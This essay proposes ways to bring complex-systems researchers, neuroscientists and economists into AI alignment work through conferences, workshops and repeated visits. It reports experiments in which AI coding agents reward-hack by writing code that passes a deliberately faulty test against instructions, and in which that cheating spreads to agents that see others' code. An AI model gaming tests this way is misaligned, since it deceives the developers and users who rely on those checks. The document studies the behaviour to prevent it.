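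### Complex systems and cheating that spreads

Companies now let many AI agents work on one project and read one another's code. If one agent finds a way to cheat, others may copy it, and testing each agent separately would miss this. Complex-systems researchers have spent decades studying how diseases and rumours spread through networks, so they could start working on this problem almost immediately.

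In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

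Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest in each network. Among the other agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. The share of cheats reached 30 percent within four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but 12 percent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

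The gap between 44 and 2 percent probably overstates how much the agents copied. After the first round, agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours, so anything that made cheating more tempting in one network would have produced both more cheats and more neighbours of cheats. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 11 percent of agents cheated, or about 21 of the 191 in each network that were free to choose. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 must have thought of cheating themselves. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted them, because in another of Vaid's experiments 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did so with an empty record. The network result also depends on a single programming problem, because all 3,055 submissions on the other one were honest.

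Smaller experiments, in which Vaid changed only what the agents saw, give better evidence of copying. When Vaid added one cheat, labelled as accepted, to the shared record, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent in the model used for the networks. Models differ a great deal, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view.

A network scientist could improve on this design. Something that needs only one contact to pass on usually travels farther through random links, which reach new parts of a network quickly, but tight clusters help when people need to hear it from several neighbours. Vaid found more cheating in random networks than in clustered ones (34 percent versus 26 percent), but had too few networks to be confident of the difference. Someone who runs hundreds of agents can choose how to connect them, so they would want to know whether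 the difference is real.

Some complexity researchers have already begun. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents how the rest of a group had divided between two opinions and asked which one they supported. The answers closely followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

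P is the probability that an agent supports opinion A. m is the group's current balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). h is the agent's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, both invented values. In an evenly divided group, each agent chooses A 60 percent of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 90 percent of the group already supports B, m is −0.8 and each agent chooses A only 6 percent of the time. The group then stays with B, although every member leans towards A.

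For one Google model, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs allowed a group to get stuck in this way. De Marzo and colleagues call this misalignment, but they mean only that a group contradicts its members' usual leaning, which may or may not be what developers and users want. They also say that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group permanently, but in their example it took 35 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50. They could predict the tipping point from two measured quantities, which is useful because a developer could then check a planned group of agents before running it.

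These researchers work at universities and complexity institutes and did not have to join an alignment organisation. Their journals do not seem to be a barrier either. *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* (De Domenico, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, argues that how agents interact will matter as much as what each can do alone.

Access to data is a bigger problem. Anyone can simulate fifty agents, but AI companies hold the records of what large groups of agents do in real use. The companies themselves still have much to learn from these records. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warns that interactions between agents could soon outnumber interactions involving people, before anyone understands how to make this go well.

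The Santa Fe Institute has brought the two sides together, though mostly for short meetings. Most of the leading AI companies sent people to a three-day studio there in March 2025, according to the institute's *Measuring AI in the world* (2025). Google DeepMind had asked the institute how to evaluate AI models that act in the world, and three of its scientists helped to organise the event. Some participants met again in London that June, but to discuss AI's effects on society and the economy. In September 2026, a two-day working group that Google partly funded discussed whether biologists' ideas about organisms that merge could help people think about humans and AI. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) reports that the group's members plan a position paper and are writing funding proposals for joint projects. The proposals are more promising, because a position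 paper doesn't commit anyone to further work.

For complex systems, the evidence favours repeated working visits. The researchers and the problem are already known, but the researchers need access to existing data, and synthesis centres were designed to make use of such data. A company could bring anonymised records of its agents' messages, and a dozen network scientists and engineers could work on them over several visits. The comparison with ecology is weakest on data ownership, because ecologists generally want other people to use their data, whereas a company may fear embarrassment or the loss of trade secrets.

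### Neuroscience and the gap between activity and cause

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers already share some tools. Interpretability researchers often use a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity fitted to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading brain scans. Researchers have also applied to artificial networks a brain-imaging method that measures how similar the responses to different inputs are.

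It is harder to show that the activity causes the behaviour. Vaid trained a probe on a small open model to detect the idea that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The 95 percent intervals overlap. Even a clear difference would not show whether the model cheats because it represents permission or the two merely occur together. To find out, someone would have to change that activity and see whether the cheating changes too.

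Neuroscientists have long dealt with this kind of mistake, because brain regions often become active during a task without being necessary for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two fields infer mechanisms from observations and proposes five principles for doing so more rigorously. Artificial networks are much easier to test, because a researcher can change any unit and run the same input again.

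Neuroscientists also have something to gain. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies interpretability to models that turn brain recordings into speech, and suggests that researchers can use such models to test ideas about computation in a system they control. People are more likely to keep coming to meetings that help with their own research.

Other proposals would use the brain as a model for safe AI rather than borrow the methods used to study it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) evaluates several, including training AI systems on brain data and copying the brain's architecture. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, want Congress to fund a five-year, $150 million project to map every connection in the brains of five small mammals with different social instincts. They hope the maps will help developers build social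 instincts into AI models. The maps would be valuable to neuroscience, but a wiring diagram doesn't show what the circuits do, and nobody knows whether a circuit copied from a vole's brain would work in a language model. Interpretability is the better subject for a first meeting because a group could get results in months.

Many neuroscientists work with AI researchers on problems other than alignment. At a workshop convened by the National Science Foundation in August 2025, participants identified three gaps in current AI: it cannot interact with the physical world, its learning is brittle, and it wastes energy and data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the workshop's report, says neuroscience and AI "remain only loosely interconnected". Work on brittle learning might make AI safer, but work on any of the three gaps could also simply make it more capable. An organiser therefore has to offer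 a specific alignment question, or the conversation will probably drift towards building better AI.

Long stays are probably difficult for neuroscientists who run laboratories. This is an inference from how laboratories work, since no study seems to have measured it. Animals need daily care, and some take months to train. The head of the laboratory supervises students, shares expensive microscopes and has promised results to funders. Experimenters can't take their laboratories to London for three months, as an economist could take a half-finished paper. Theoretical neuroscientists are much freer to travel, which may be one reason alignment programmes seem to attract people who work with models and data.

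Short visits would suit experimenters better. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lead the Nature of Intelligence project, which plans six in-person meetings at the Santa Fe Institute. The third lasted three days in spring 2026 and brought together neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers, according to the institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026). If the others are as long, members will spend 18 days there in total, about as long as a member of a NESCent working group. The project shows that busy people will agree to such a schedule, but its subject is the nature of intelligence, and the existential risks of AI were only one theme of the third meeting.

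An alignment version could begin with a shared exercise, as the phage course did. The organisers would plant a known mechanism in a small network and ask neuroscientists and interpretability researchers to find it together. Because the organisers would know the answer, they could also see which methods work, and they would learn within a week if a favourite method doesn't transfer. The group could then agree on two or three open models to study between visits, and a computational postdoc could stay with the alignment team to continue the work. Apart from the schedule, this proposal is inferred from phage research and ecology.

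### Economics and contracts that leave things out

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever performs it the agent. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect everything that isn't on the test. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems, whose developers also can't measure everything they care about.

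Vaid's agents behaved much as an economist would predict. After reading a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, although they worked alone and had seen no one else do it. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. The second group worked in teams, so the comparison is imperfect, but the sentence about what counts as success seems to have made a large difference.

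A second idea is the incomplete contract. No contract covers every situation, but a salesperson told to increase revenue still knows not to forge invoices, because laws and customs fill the gaps. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes how Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in 2019, treating the reward that developers give a model as an incomplete contract. It calls their work mostly a conceptual framework, so much remains to be done.

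An example from The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* shows that existing theorems need careful adaptation. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll asked how a principal should pay an agent who may have options the principal doesn't know about. The best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose the share is half, and one known method produces 100 at a cost to the agent of 10. The agent earns 50 − 10 = 40 from this method, and will choose a different one only if it earns them at least as much. Half the output must therefore be worth at least 40, so the output is at least 80 and the principal keeps at least 40, whatever else the agent can do.

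Carroll's result assumes that the agent has no option, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. That is reasonable for most employees but not for a very capable AI system. The Alignment Project asks economists to find the best arrangement without this assumption. It also points out that developers can change what an AI system wants by training it, while an employer usually has to take a worker's preferences as given. Most of the theory leaves out this difference. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) begins to develop a general theory of AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown.

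Such work is still rare. *Announcing Mechanism Design for AI Safety Reading Group* attributes this partly to a shortage of people who know both technical AI safety and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired result. Economists are interested in AI, but mostly in its effects on jobs and growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine grand challenges, one of which is safety risks.

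The three also organised a workshop at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research, where most of the papers concerned AI's effects on the economy. Critics got an unusually large share of the time. According to NBER, each paper's authors had 20 minutes, an assigned discussant had 10, and questions took 20. An alignment workshop could keep this format and assign a machine-learning researcher to discuss each economist's paper, and an economist to discuss each machine-learning paper. Discussants have to read a paper closely enough to criticise it in public. No study has measured how assigning them affects collaboration, though, and the evidence on assigned conversations comes from Scialog, where people met before they had written anything.

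Behavioural economics grew partly through summer workshops for young economists, and something similar has begun for AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, written by the organisers, describes a two-week course at Stanford in August 2025. It drew 48 students, 32 of whom were doing or about to start doctorates in economics. One of the twenty main lectures was on AI safety, and a few others covered existential risk and governance. Students rated the course highly but wanted more time to meet one another and an introduction to AI terminology to match the opening review of economics. The organisers plan to act on this advice, but they did not run the course in 2026.

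The University of Chicago's Booth School held a shorter programme that August, the *AI & Economics Summer Institute*. It had four days of classes over a long weekend, with Sunday free and office hours on each teaching day, followed by a research conference. The first day included 90 minutes on AI safety. Of the 31 participants listed, five mention alignment or misaligned AI in their research descriptions, though one of them uses alignment as a tool for marketing. That is a small group, but larger than one would expect in a single economics department.

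These schools could probably do for alignment what the behavioural workshop did for its field, but they would need to change what they teach, because students who spend two weeks on growth models will go home and write about growth. An alignment school could give pairs of students a theorem like Carroll's, ask which assumption fails for AI and have them try to repair it. Each pair would have the start of a paper in a form that other economists can judge. The school would also have to run every year, because a student can't plan a dissertation around a course that may not return.

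Money and jobs matter at least as much. NBER's *Digital Economics and AI Tutorial*, which invites doctoral students to stay for a research meeting, pays part of their hotel costs but not their travel. That will put some people off, especially those from poorer universities or other continents. Hiring committees in economics also give great weight to one major paper, so a student may reasonably avoid a topic that few referees understand. Established theorists such as Bergemann and Morris can lower this risk by publishing on alignment and writing references for students who work on it.

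### Three designs and the steps between them

The evidence suggests using each format for a different purpose. None of the studies this table draws on were about alignment, so the last column lists what an organiser would have to assume.

| Design | Job | Evidence from | Inference needed for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large conference | Finding people | Political science, computer science | People will look beyond their own topics |
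| Workshop with assigned discussions | Forming teams | Mainly early-career natural scientists | Teams can cope with very different methods and standards of proof |
| Repeated visits with residents | Finishing work | Mainly ecology | Members will make time and companies will share data |

The assumption about large conferences is the least safe. At the conferences studied, people seem to have mostly found partners and ideas close to their own work. A conference is still an easy place to look for people. *The 2026 ESIF Economics and AI+ML Meeting* (Joachims, 2025) announced a June conference at Cornell University for economists and computer scientists, with keynote lectures and parallel sessions. An alignment organiser could go there with a list of twenty speakers to meet, which would probably work better than waiting for them to come to a session on alignment.

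Assigned discussions are the best-supported way to turn acquaintances into teams, although the studies mostly counted grant applications. The organiser would also need seed money, because Scialog's participants were competing for it and might not have formed teams otherwise. Policy meetings seldom offer any. For example, a 2026 workshop in Washington brought together more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Such a meeting can inform its participants, but most will return to their own projects unless someone gives them a joint task and the money to do it.

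Repeated visits are the only format with much evidence on whether groups finish papers. They are also fairly cheap for the funder. The members of a group may find that they have nothing to say to each other and never meet a second time. An organiser can reduce this risk by funding only teams that have already written a proposal together.

It would help to recruit for a problem rather than for a discipline. At Harvard, a shared disease seems to have mattered more than a shared profession. For AI alignment, the shared problem could be cheating among agents. An economist might ask how to reward an agent for reporting a faulty test, while a network scientist works out which connections let cheating spread and a neuroscientist tests whether the "permission" activity causes it. All three could use the same runs of the same agents.

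Putting economists, network scientists and engineers in one group from the start would be risky, however. Synthesis centres mostly joined neighbouring topics, so their record is weak evidence of how such a mixed group would fare. A more cautious organiser might begin with two groups, one pairing economists with engineers and the other pairing network scientists with engineers, and merge them once each had a result the other wanted. A resident who attended both groups' meetings would be well placed to notice when that happened.

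### Whether there is enough time

The strongest objection to all of this is that it is too slow. Working groups usually take two or three years, and new fields take decades. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which could presumably do a working group's research itself. By then, the period in which people most needed the results might be over.

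Not everyone expects this so soon. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, but also saw about a 20 percent chance of an explosive acceleration in AI before 2029. A funder who agreed with him would still have to take short timelines seriously.

A working group that started in early 2027 would finish in 2029 or 2030. If Hassabis is right, most of its papers would come out around the time they were overtaken, or later. Founding a discipline in the usual way looks hopeless on Hassabis's timetable and not easy on Erdil's. Behavioural economists held their first summer workshop 16 years after Kahneman and Thaler's year at Stanford, and the same interval from 2027 would end in 2043.

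But alignment researchers already have money, students and a name for the field, so they could start with the summer school instead of repeating that history in order. At least 30 students from the first ten years of Delbrück's course became recognised researchers. That pace would be useful if full automation arrives around 2040, but it would be too slow to help much if it arrives in 2029.

Short timelines therefore weaken the case for building a field much more than the case for meeting. An economist who spends three days with an alignment team may point out a flaw in a reward scheme that the team can fix the following week. Organisers could also hold three working visits in six months instead of two years. This might not work, because members of ecological groups do much of the analysis between visits and have other jobs. A funder could pay to release participants from teaching, but that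 would cost far more than their accommodation.

Another reply is that alignment research will need outsiders even if AI systems soon do most of it. Someone will have to judge whether the research is sound, because a team worried about its AI system's aims can't simply rely on the system's own assessment. An economist or neuroscientist with a year's training in alignment could check parts of the work that computer scientists might miss. This argument is plausible but easy to abuse, since it could justify training almost anyone. It is strongest for people who can learn enough within a year to check something, which again favours problems close to what they already know.

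A sensible funder would probably divide the money between short and long projects. If there is an even chance that AI will overtake a three-year project before it produces anything, the project has to offer about twice the benefit of one that is safely finished in six months. Some long projects will meet that standard, such as a summer school that trains thirty people a year. But most of the first grants should go to workshops and compressed visits, and later grants should depend on what these produce and how fast AI is advancing by then.

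### What AI research assistants change

AI assistants can shorten some of these timetables. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that coding agents let neuroscientists specify a model in hours instead of months. An assistant could also do much of a working group's data cleaning overnight. The group might then leave its first visit with results rather than a list of tasks.

The gains will be uneven. Cattuto and Vespignani (2026), in *Computational models of complex systems meet AI agents*, think that complex-systems research suits AI agents well, but most of its simulators have controls and outputs that text-based agents can't easily use. Someone has to build suitable interfaces first, which would be a good task for a resident. Theoretical economists may benefit sooner. At *AI-Driven Research in Econ-CS*, a Google Research workshop in Rome in July 2026, researchers in economics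 and computation planned to share their experience of using AI for tasks such as literature reviews and proofs.

AI assistants may also change whom a centre should employ. They can do some of the work that residents do between visits. But residents who carry ideas between groups become more valuable, because groups that work faster will have more ideas to share. A new centre could find out how much residents still add by giving every group the same assistants but only half the groups a resident.

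Vocabulary should also become less of a barrier. An economist can ask an AI assistant to explain reward models in the language of contracts, and can repeat basic questions without embarrassment. But the economist may then stop looking for a collaborator in machine learning, and could write a paper that is technically correct yet addresses a problem no alignment researcher has. Meeting researchers is a good way to learn which problems they have, so organisers may want to spend less of a visit on tutorials and more on arguing about what to work on.

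Groups that share AI assistants will also face the problem that Vaid studied. Their agents will read one another's code in a common store, so if one finds a way to cheat a faulty check, the others may learn it. Catching the cheat may not be enough. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them visible in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and getting warnings from honest agents to the team before anyone accepts the work. It isn't yet known whether deleting rejected cheats would also help, but a working group could test this on its own agents during a first visit.
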